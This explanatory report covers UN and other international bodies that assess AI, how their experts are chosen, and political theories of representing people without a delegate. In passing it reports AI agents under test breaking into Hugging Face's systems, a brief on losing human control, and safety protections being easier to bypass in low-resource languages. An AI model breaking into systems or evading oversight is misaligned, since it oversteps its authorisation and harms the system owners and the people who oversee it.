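# How international scientific bodies on AI represent people outside state delegations

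## The international bodies that assess AI and what they are asked to do

Since 2023, governments have set up several international bodies to assess artificial intelligence (AI) and discuss how to govern it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), a scientific assessment that began after a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in February 2026 to report on what research shows about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is the UN's annual meeting of governments and other participants, first held in Geneva in July 2026. These bodies advise or host discussion but cannot bind governments or companies, and the people whose lives AI changes do not elect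 any of their members.

State delegations, the officials who speak and negotiate for governments, have the most secure place at international meetings. The UN calls other participants, such as companies, universities and civil society organisations, "stakeholders". Most people belong to neither group. If a call-centre worker's employer brings in a chatbot, her government's delegation may have other priorities, and she probably doesn't belong to an organisation that sends anyone to these meetings. "Affected publics" means everyone whose life AI changes, including her, whether or not a government speaks for them.

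### The states outside earlier AI initiatives

The case for a UN body rested partly on how many states did not belong to existing AI initiatives. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary expert group that advised the Secretary-General, checked which states were party to seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 states were party to none. Of the other 68 states, 44 had joined only one or two.

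The sample included the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and of the G20, both from 2019, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention between 2022 and 2024. The rest were a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. In the African group, 48 of 54 states were party to none of the seven, as were 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The same was true of one of the 23 states in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

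The number of states that endorsed all seven initiatives depends partly on which initiatives were chosen. One was a G7 statement, so no state outside the G7 could have endorsed all seven. The count of 118 states that endorsed none is more reliable, because a single endorsement would have taken a state off the list, although a state could hardly endorse the declaration of a summit to which it wasn't invited. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence also left out regional initiatives and the UN's own instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The count therefore covers only a particular set of clubs and summits, and some of the 118 had a say elsewhere. But the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, later also found wide exclusion. It concluded in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that more than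 100 countries still had no meaningful voice in AI governance, even after India and the African Union had helped to shape the outcome of the 2025 summit in Paris.

Many of these states have since joined international discussions of AI through their UN membership. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Only 75 states had been party to any of the seven earlier initiatives, so more than 80 of those delegations must have come from the other 118. But a delegation can attend a two-day meeting without agreeing to anything or changing anything. Both figures also count states, and a government can join every initiative while large parts of its population go unheard in all of them.

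The advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue as remedies, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as one precedent for the panel. In September 2024 the UN's member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They then spent most of a year negotiating the details and disputing how much control governments should have over the experts. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN's summary of that day's speeches, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows two different hopes for the panel and dialogue. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for their full inclusion in shaping AI governance, which would give more states a larger role. Denmark's delegate, speaking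 for the European Union, wanted openings for people outside governments and stressed the experts' independence and the part that stakeholders would play in the Global Dialogue.

### What Resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly founded both UN bodies through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its preamble limits both bodies to the non-military domain. If a company sells the same model to a hospital and an air force, the UN Panel's remit covers only the hospital's use.

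The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve "in their personal capacity" for three years. The Secretary-General proposes the names after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may be UN staff. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest and, once appointed, keep the disclosure up to date. Because members serve in a personal capacity, a member from Chile does not speak for Chile or her employer and is free from their instructions. It also means that nobody in Chile, in government or outside it, has a spokesperson on the Panel. The UN confirms in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* that the body represents no single country or group of countries.

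Its main duty is to produce one report a year, along with thematic briefs whenever its members think one is necessary. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members may tell governments what is likely to follow from a choice, but not which choice to make. Climate scientists on the IPCC work under much the same formula.

In practice, description and advice are hard to separate. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who chairs the UN Panel with Bengio, briefed the General Assembly in June 2026. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she told delegates that the window to act was open and that the members were asking them to use it, but she named no particular action. In September the members published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI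 had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief describes how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage risk through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also quotes Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI engineering, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Readers would take that as advice, though only of a general kind.

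The members synthesise and analyse "existing research". The Assembly did not ask them to run experiments, conduct surveys or take testimony. This is the usual arrangement for a scientific assessment, since 40 part-time experts could not produce much original research and would probably do it worse than the specialists they cite. However, a harm that no researcher has studied has no obvious way into the report. The UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also describes an "evidence dilemma" for decision-makers, who cannot govern AI well without evidence but may not get firm evidence until it is too late to act. Because AI changes from month to month, this dilemma affects an annual report too. Thematic briefs are the only means in the resolution for the members to publish faster.

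The Assembly left most working methods to the members. Bengio told delegates in June that they had formed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole UN Panel met weekly, online or in person, and a small editorial group with volunteers from each working group handled urgent decisions. The 40 members broadly agree on the resulting Preliminary Report, though under its disclaimer no member has to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa cautioned that working this way draws members toward the centre, so delegates should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

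Two clauses provide for outside involvement. The members may "consult informally with external experts", and "inclusive participation" is among the principles meant to guide their work. The UN General Assembly set no procedure for applying that principle, so the members don't have to call for comments or answer any they receive. The arrangement for member states is firmer, because the co-chairs must brief the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year. At the June 2026 session, any delegation could press a microphone button and speak for three minutes, or for five on behalf of a group.

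Paragraphs 4 to 8 set up the Global Dialogue. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, on the margins of other UN meetings. It involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the programme must contain a plenary open to both, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the UN Panel's annual report and thematic discussions. The Assembly listed seven themes:

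- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to develop and use AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

This is less than the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had recommended. It wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year. It also wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies, but the resolution has no clause on this.

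Each Global Dialogue ends with a summary drafted by its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who also choose the main topics. Their summary records what the two diplomats heard, and nobody votes on it. After the Geneva meeting, the co-chairs reported four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's library entry *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

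The second Global Dialogue should produce something closer to an agreed text. Under paragraph 8, its co-chairs will hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and these will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The co-chairs must take stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments have the right to agree. This may make paragraph 8 the most important in the resolution for anyone without a delegation, because this is the only stage where agreement is the aim.

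Both bodies have limited funding. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", which means without a new budget. It also encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, on condition that the donations are made public, and mentioned travel support for participants from developing countries as one use for the money. In his June briefing, Bengio called the in-person meeting in Madrid in April "an unequivocal success" and appealed for funds to hold more.

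Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of both bodies during the review of the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. It set no expiry date, so the clause is more an opportunity to change or end the arrangement than a deadline. The first 40 members' terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. States could therefore rewrite the mandate before those terms end.

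### The AI Safety Report and the smaller forums

Governments at the Bletchley summit backed a shared scientific assessment of the most capable AI systems, and the British government asked Bengio to chair it. The resulting AI Safety Report has no founding resolution. Bengio leads a team of writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. About thirty governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominate experts to an advisory panel. These experts give technical feedback on drafts but do not write the text and cannot veto it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for an AI summit.

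States appoint the UN Panel's authors but have no right to approve its findings, whereas in the AI Safety Report they have no say over who writes, but their nominees see the text before it is published. Neither assessment reserves a place for anyone who was not picked by a government, a UN official or a chair. The AI Safety Report deals mainly with the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, while the UN Panel must also cover opportunities and wider effects on society. The two are not fully separate sources of evidence, because Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other, and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report cites an October 2025 update of the AI Safety Report.

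The AI summits bring together governments, companies and invited guests, and end in voluntary declarations. After Bletchley, they were held in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and India in February 2026 (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of governments launched in 2020, brings officials and experts together on practical projects and has been part of the OECD's work since 2024. An international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, links government bodies whose technical staff work on methods for testing AI models. Some of these institutes also test models, which neither the UN Panel nor the AI Safety Report does.

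### Chronology to December 2026

- 25 September 2025: The UN launches the Global Dialogue at a meeting in New York.
- 12 February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, a result that the South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries, reports. Some 70 of the 193 member states cast no vote.
- 3 March 2026: The members hold their first meeting and elect Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs.
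- 19 June 2026: The co-chairs give the General Assembly their first update.
- 1 July 2026: The UN Panel publishes its Preliminary Report.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Global Dialogue takes place in Geneva, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs.
- 21 September 2026: The UN Panel releases its first thematic brief, on AI agents and the risk of losing human control.
- 16 October 2026: The President of the General Assembly appoints the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue.
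- 20 November 2026: The UN Innovation Network lists a further brief by the UN Panel, on countries' capacity to use AI.
- 3–4 May 2027: The second Global Dialogue is due to meet in New York.

The preliminary report that governments discussed in Geneva was a partial assessment. The UN had announced in its FAQ that the UN Panel would present its first annual report in July 2026. The members were appointed less than five months before that date, and Bengio told the General Assembly that the first annual report would come in 2027. Governments should receive the full assessment in May 2027, when the consultations on common understandings are also on the agenda.

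The November brief also considers which users of AI are left out. According to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the members found large gaps in how well AI systems perform in many underrepresented languages. Users can also get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Having access to AI is therefore not enough to benefit from it, and a government that relies on English test results may misjudge how well the systems serve its own population.

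### The powers these bodies lack

According to the UN's FAQ, the UN Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The UN also states that the Global Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". Neither can ban a product, fine a company, license a model or order anyone to shut down a system.

UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 also gives the UN Panel no right to documents, data or access to a model, so its members depend on what companies, governments and outside researchers choose to release. The Panel cannot inspect a laboratory or summon a witness, and no government or company has to reply to its findings. The closest the resolution comes to requiring a response is paragraph 9, which "encourages" UN agencies to consider the work of the Panel and the Global Dialogue when they help countries build capacity. Neither body can secure guaranteed funding for itself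 or extend its own mandate. The AI Safety Report has even less formal backing, since no standing assembly has to receive it and the governments that nominated reviewers can ignore it.

The UN Security Council can bind the UN's member states. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, where ministers discussed the most advanced models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded for the United States by warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States holds a veto in the Council, so the Council is unlikely to create binding powers over AI while that remains the American position.

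People affected by AI face a narrower gap, which states could close without giving anyone binding powers. Under Resolution 79/325, a person harmed by an AI system cannot file a complaint with the UN Panel, require its members to look into the case, or oblige them to answer a request for a correction. The members may choose to listen to her, and Bengio told the General Assembly in June that they might set up a way to consult outside experts and stakeholders, but that would be their decision and they could reverse it.

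## What it means to represent people who sent no delegate

No international body on AI has to hear from people harmed by AI systems, but someone inside one of these bodies may still represent them. Whether anyone does depends on what "represent" means. A lawyer represents a client, a member of parliament represents a district, a sample of voters represents an electorate, and a flag represents a country. An expert on the UN Panel could represent a call-centre worker in one of these senses but not the others.

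### From elected spokespeople to self-appointed ones

Most later writing on the subject starts from the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, distinguished five senses of the word. Suppose a hospital puts a former patient on the committee that decides whether to buy an AI system. She could represent the other patients:

- by authorisation, if they gave her the right to speak for them, for example by electing her
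- by accountability, if they can question her afterwards, and sanction or remove her
- descriptively, if she resembles them, say in age, language or illness
- symbolically, if people look at her and see "the patients", as they see a country in its flag
- substantively, if she acts in their interests, whoever put her there

Resemblance and symbolism are ways of standing for people that require no action. A former patient on a committee could stay silent for a year and still resemble other patients. Pitkin put most weight on substantive representation, and defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". A committee member who works out what patients need without ever consulting them does not meet this definition, even if she is right, because she is not responsive to them.

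The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke defended acting for people without their authorisation. As Pitkin recounts, he held that Birmingham had "virtual" representation in the British Parliament although it elected nobody, because Bristol's elected members spoke for the trading interest, to which both cities belonged. He could argue this because he believed that each place had one interest, and that interests were few, fixed and independent of what any individual wanted. An expert panel offers most people similar representation. A member who studies work in Brazil may serve workers in Ghana well, as long as workers in both countries need the same things. If their needs diverge, she may never find out, and nobody in Ghana can remove her.

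The political theorist Michael Saward thinks Pitkin took too much for granted about the people being represented. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that anyone who claims to represent a group also describes it, and that others can contest the description. He breaks such a claim into five parts: a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which relates to a referent, before an audience. In Geneva, a charity (the maker) might present its director (the subject) as the voice of exploited data workers (the object) to government delegates (the audience). The referent is the actual workers, some of whom may worry less about exploitation than about losing their jobs. Every such description leaves something out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* even counts the opinions and interests that nobody voices among the components of representation.

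Audiences can reject a claim to represent people. Before the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, but in Saward's reading the vote did not support that portrayal. The people Howard described could respond by voting. By contrast, delegates in Geneva may know little about data workers, who aren't there to object to claims about them. Saward warns that a claim can silence people by replacing their voice with someone else's. It can also help them, because once a charity has put a group on the agenda, the group has a name it can use when disputing what the charity said.

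The charity's director is unelected, and Montanaro (2018), in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, calls people and organisations in this position self-appointed representatives. The title comes from a question *The Economist* asked in 2000 about protest groups that claimed to act for the world's poor. The magazine thought the answer was obvious and damning, but Montanaro treats the question as open. In her account, people are represented when someone makes their interests "perceptible and relevant" to a body whose decisions could help or harm them. An unelected organisation can do this if the decision-makers accept it in the role, as the World Bank accepted Oxfam in talks on debt relief.

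Montanaro judges such an organisation by separating the people it claims to speak for from the people who can approve or sanction it. The singer Bono claims to speak for Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but he seeks approval from the members of his organisation ONE, who numbered more than 7 million in 2016. Montanaro advises caution when the two groups are mostly different people, because the organisation may serve its members and donors before the people it claims to speak for. It may still help those people, though not in a way she would call democratic. Anyone could apply her test to an organisation that speaks at the Global Dialogue by asking who can dismiss its director.

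Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, argues that people can become informal representatives without wanting the role or knowing they have it. The role requires only "audience uptake", meaning that an audience takes someone to speak for others. In December 1955, for example, the mayor of Montgomery, Alabama, asked a delegation of Black residents who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin Luther King, who by his own account had neither started nor suggested the bus boycott they had come to discuss. Salkin holds that the role brings duties, because the representative now influences how others see the group. By this reasoning, if delegates took an African member's remarks on the UN Panel as the view of African workers, she would acquire some duty to those workers, even though she serves in a personal capacity.

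In *Discursive Representation*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008) also discuss Bono, who said of the Africans he spoke for, "They haven't asked me to represent them". Dryzek and Niemeyer conclude that he represents a discourse about Africa. A discourse is a shared set of concepts and assumptions about an issue, including who can act and from what motives. One discourse might treat AI as a race between countries, another as a matter of product safety, and another as a dispute between employers and workers.

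Dryzek and Niemeyer propose a Chamber of Discourses, in which every relevant discourse would have a spokesperson regardless of how many people subscribed to it. The idea suits international bodies because they have no defined electorate. It also allows for people with conflicting views, such as a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another to protect her job. The drawback for affected publics is that a chamber could hold a lively debate about data workers without hearing from any of them. Dryzek and Niemeyer partly concede this when they say that Bono's discourse may be only weakly present in Africa.

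### Views, interests and evidence

Someone who speaks for others may convey their views, their interests or evidence about them. Suppose a clinic uses AI to write up consultations. The patients may say they like it because the doctor now looks at them instead of a screen. They also have an interest in a correct medical record, and a study might find that the system garbles one sentence in twenty when they speak in dialect. Only the patients can supply their views, though a survey can collect them. An outsider can argue for their interests but may misjudge them. A researcher can measure the error rate without asking the patients what they want.

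The UN Panel's members synthesise existing research, so it mainly provides evidence. Pitkin, in a passage that Saward quotes, described this kind of representation as "a giving of information about" people, as opposed to acting for them. Saward replies that somebody has to construct the picture of those people, and does so selectively. For example, a study could portray the clinic's patients as speakers of a dialect by counting mistranscribed words, or as customers by counting complaints. Either portrayal could be accurate and still miss what worries the patients.

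People's influence over a body can also be more or less secure. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) distinguish voting from standing to speak, for example in a city council or at the UN, and from passive influence, where rules oblige decision-makers to review the effects on people who never appear. A hearing is weaker than standing because it depends on someone in the room choosing to listen. People with standing hold a right, for instance to speak, submit evidence or receive an answer, and whoever refuses them breaks a rule. A vote gives them a share in the decision itself. At the UN Panel, affected publics may get a hearing, but they have no standing or vote.

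### Four people without a delegate of their own

A patient who speaks a language with little digital text may receive her discharge instructions from an AI translation system. Part of her difficulty, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), is that poor infrastructure makes local data hard to collect and process in many countries, so the resulting systems under-represent local languages. If her country is a democracy, she helped to authorise the government that sent its delegation, though her single vote also covered taxes and roads. A UN Panel member of her nationality may have a different mother tongue. Neither fact matters very much, because nobody disputes that she needs to know the right dose. She lacks evidence about whether the system translates it correctly. An expert of any nationality who got the system tested in her language would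 represent her substantively, and would help her more than a compatriot who did not.

People may disagree about what would benefit a worker who labels images and ranks chatbot answers for a company abroad. Higher pay would help her unless the company moved the work elsewhere, an objection that *The Economist* raised about factory labour standards in the article Montanaro discusses. Her government may want to keep the contracts, and a foreign charity may want a campaign. She has to live with the choice between a raise and a more secure job, so her views count for more than an expert's guess. But she has little power to press them. Thomas Christiano, a contributor to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, starts from the observation that the side with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power, since the worker needs the job more than the employer needs her. A union could collect the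 workers' views and elect a spokesperson whom they could replace. If they had no union, a researcher's survey could report their views but would give them no control over how anyone used the answers.

An eleven-year-old who talks to a chatbot every night cannot elect or remove a representative. *Defining the demos*, an article on who belongs in an electorate, argues that only agents can have a vote, because democratic procedures are about agency, and that some beings with interests are not agents. A child that age is an agent in only some matters. Parents, teachers, charities and the company's own safety staff could all offer to act for her, but they all have concerns of their own.

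Bowman (2022) reports in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has suggested "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. Guardians for children would have the same defect, since neither group could dismiss its guardians. Children's own accounts would still be useful evidence, because children know what they ask chatbots and may notice harms or comforts that adults miss.

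The dissident already has a delegate, who works for the government that uses AI to monitor her. Other states accept him as her country's representative, but she did not authorise him, cannot hold him to account, and has reason to fear what he does with anything he learns. An expert may share her nationality but have family within the government's reach. Evidence about her case can also put her at risk, because the detail needed to convince readers may identify her. Exiles could speak in her place. In the volume that Bowman edited, Ashwini Vasanthakumar argues that people driven out of a country often keep a stake in how it fares and may legitimately have some influence there. But exiles can't publish the names of the people who asked them to speak, so nobody else can check the authorisation that Montanaro would look for.

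A procedure that suits one of these people can endanger another. Testifying in open session would give the worker a public record to cite, but it could put the dissident in prison.

### Who has a claim to a say

The case for making room for such people has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People affected by a decision have a claim to a say in it.
2. Governments do not carry the claims of everyone they govern, or of people harmed by companies abroad.
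3. Advisory bodies influence decisions.
4. So these bodies should carry the missing claims.

Each premise holds, but in a weaker form than the one listed. The claim that people affected by a decision should have a say in it is the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray trace to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. Its modern form owes most to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But it also troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

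The philosopher Robert Goodin showed how far the principle of including everyone affected by a decision could extend. Suppose a government is deciding whether border guards may use face recognition. Foreign travellers will be affected if it says yes but not if it says no. Nobody can list the people actually affected until the government has decided, yet that list was supposed to determine who takes part in the decision. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) considers including everyone whom any of the options could affect, compared with the status quo.

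But someone must also choose the options, and since an agenda could contain almost anything, almost anyone could claim a part in setting it. The principle then means giving "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Goodin accepts this as the democratic ideal, but since nobody could run such a system, he falls back on international law under which affected people could receive compensation. General-purpose AI comes close to his extreme case, because a company that changes how its model answers medical questions changes the advice people get in many countries at once.

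Goodin's difficulty is serious for votes, which require a list of voters, but much less so for hearings. The UN Panel could accept written evidence from anyone without first defining who is affected. Its members would still have to decide what to read first. Fung and Gray describe a version of the principle that would help, in which influence rises with a person's stake. Parent–teacher associations already work roughly like this, since they admit only a school's parents and teachers.

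Fung and Gray also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. When a decision damages people's important interests and they have no way to influence it, someone should investigate why. A single case is enough to prompt this, without a list of everyone affected. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin argues that even an ideal democracy, which could include any number of people, should limit what they may decide.

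The stricter all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who are subject to a law, so it would give nobody a say in the UN Panel or the Global Dialogue, which make no laws. In Bowman's volume, Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman defend the principle, David Miller criticises both principles, and Goodin and Arrhenius reject several accounts of what it means to be subject to a law. Goodin uses a fishing quota to show what the principle misses. The quota binds only a country's own fishing crews but affects foreign crews too. AI rules can also affect people outside the places that make them. Okolo and Raji describe how the European Union's standards spread to countries that had no part in writing them.

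Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it anyway. One could then give votes only to the people a law binds and still owe everyone else a hearing.

Other critics doubt that having a say is what affected people need most. Anna Stilz, one of the contributors Fung and Gray discuss, points out that a minority such as the Navajo may have votes but too few to defend its interests. She adds that giving outsiders influence can undermine a group's power to govern itself. Joseph Carens, who writes on immigration, thinks what states decide matters more than who takes part. The dissident might well agree, since a ban on the surveillance would help her more than ten minutes of speaking time.

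Even so, someone has to notice when a government breaks such a ban. Laura Valentini rejects the all-affected principle as a way to allocate decision-making power, but still holds that political decisions should take affected interests into account almost everywhere. These objections leave affected people with a claim to have their interests considered, though not a claim to a vote. Where outsiders can't settle what a person's interest is, as with the data worker, this becomes a claim to be heard.

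### Whether governments already speak for everyone

Dryzek and Niemeyer think that an international body made up of states generally represents peoples only "at one very considerable remove", though a patient with a competent and honest health ministry may need no other spokesperson. Some of those states are not democracies, and even fair elections can leave people poorly represented. Montanaro notes that under winner-takes-all rules, a party that comes first in every district takes every seat, even if most people voted for someone else. A government can also learn almost nothing about what a voter thinks of AI from a single vote on a whole party platform.

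Companies widen the gap. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that a few private companies make many of the important decisions about the most advanced AI, including what to build, what safeguards to use and when to release it. The data worker has no vote in the country where her work ends up. Terry Macdonald, another contributor Fung and Gray discuss, argues that governments along a supply chain are often more beholden to the companies than to their own citizens. She concludes that residents are entitled to bypass their governments and help regulate the companies directly.

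People can lack a say even in decisions meant to help them. Fung and Gray report that the Gates Foundation spent about $100 million on AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some attribute these increases to health workers leaving primary care for better-paid AIDS work. The people affected had little opportunity to influence the foundation.

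Chesterman also stresses that states keep formidable power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. A government with a large market can refuse a product or set conditions for it, so its citizens can seek influence through their own government, an option that people in a small, poor country may lack. The premise therefore applies much more to some people than to others, and a body that wants to fill the gap would have to find out whom it affects most.

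Some people accept that there is a gap but deny that anyone except a state may fill it. The critics Montanaro quotes complain that non-governmental organisations never face voters and are not accountable to any political community. On this view, only a state can authorise someone to speak for its people abroad, and admitting self-appointed groups would shift influence from governments with a mandate to organisations that can afford to travel. This concern is sound when applied to the groups most likely to attend.

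The argument that only governments have a mandate to speak for their people does not justify excluding everyone else, because it assumes that every government has such a mandate, and a dissident's government does not. A mandate is also needed only by people who claim to speak for others. A data worker who describes her own contract needs no authorisation, and neither does a researcher who reports an error rate. States already authorised something other than state representation when they set up the UN Panel, and they could authorise a procedure for receiving outside evidence in the same way.

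### Whether a scientific panel owes people representation

People left out of the UN Panel's reports have a stronger claim to be included when governments give the reports more weight. The reports can influence a government even if it doesn't follow their advice. Several of the contributors whom Fung and Gray discuss want the all-affected principle to cover the agendas and background conditions that shape decisions before anyone makes them. A scientific assessment has influence at that stage, by helping to settle which problems governments regard as real.

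Even if all three premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. People may have unmet claims, and an advisory body may have influence, but that body may not be the right one to represent those claims. A union, a court, a national parliament or a citizens' assembly (made up of ordinary people chosen by lottery) might do it better.

A scientific panel seems an especially poor place to represent people, because its job is to find out what is true. A mistranslated dosage is wrong whether or not a patient sits on the panel, and experts who had to speak for constituencies might start bargaining over findings. On this view, the UN Panel owes everyone the same truth, not representation. This is a good reason not to fill its seats with delegates from affected groups.

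This is a poor reason to exclude those groups, because a panel that hears from fewer people will miss more of its own mistakes. Dryzek and Niemeyer draw on a tradition, running from John Stuart Mill to Karl Popper, that values democracy because it exposes proposals to criticism from many directions. For that purpose, every viewpoint should be represented, but not in proportion to the number of people who share it. They cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation, the tendency of groups whose members start out leaning one way to move further that way as they talk. Even a position that nobody holds can be useful, which is presumably why the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood.

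Dryzek and Niemeyer were writing about policy, which leaves more room for perspective than questions of fact do, but a group of experts can still get facts wrong together. If all 40 members had read only tests in English, they could agree on a statement about how well AI works that was false for the patient, and rereading those tests more carefully would not reveal the mistake. The patient or a nurse on her ward could quickly point it out.

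A panel also has to judge whose problems matter when it chooses which questions to ask, because far more is true about AI than fits in an annual report. A data worker can fairly complain if the panel never asks about her working conditions, even though she has no right to dictate the answer.

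## Who the experts are and how they were chosen

The 40 people who choose the UN Panel's questions were selected through an open competition. Governments could nominate candidates, but UN officials chose the winners, and the General Assembly then appointed them.

### From 2,600 applications to one list

In 2025, negotiators disagreed about how much a government's nomination should count. Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments more involved in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Rahimi-Midani (2025) writes in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* that Iran wanted selection to stay "firmly under the authority of Member States".

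A June draft from the United Nations (2025) required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from states and to "other nominations". By mid-July, in a further draft from the United Nations (2025), negotiators had removed both requirements, along with the limit of two members per nationality. In August the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that restored the limit and the requirement to consider states' nominations, but not the one covering other nominations. Anyone could still apply, but the resolution did not entitle a trade union's nominee, for example, to the same consideration as a state's.

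The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. The call listed three broad fields: AI itself, its applications, and related subjects such as ethics, rights, governance and effects on society. A sociologist who studied call centres could therefore have applied, but a call-centre worker would have struggled to show "outstanding expertise" in any of them.

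The post is also unpaid. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that most members were attending two or three meetings a week, according to UN Transcripts. A salaried professor may be able to fit that in, but someone paid by the hour probably can't. The terms of the post would therefore have narrowed the field even if the criteria had not.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants. Secretary-General António Guterres called this an "independent review" in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The reviewers were independent of governments and companies, but they were part of the UN system, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies also coordinates the UN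 Panel's secretariat.

Guterres published his 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Amandeep Gill, who heads the digital office, told journalists that the reviewers had looked for globally recognised expertise and had also considered geography and gender (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*). The list had 19 women and 21 men. In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats the criteria from the resolution but does not explain how the reviewers weighed them or say how many of the 40 were nominated by a government.

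### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly set up the UN Panel without a vote, but six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches.

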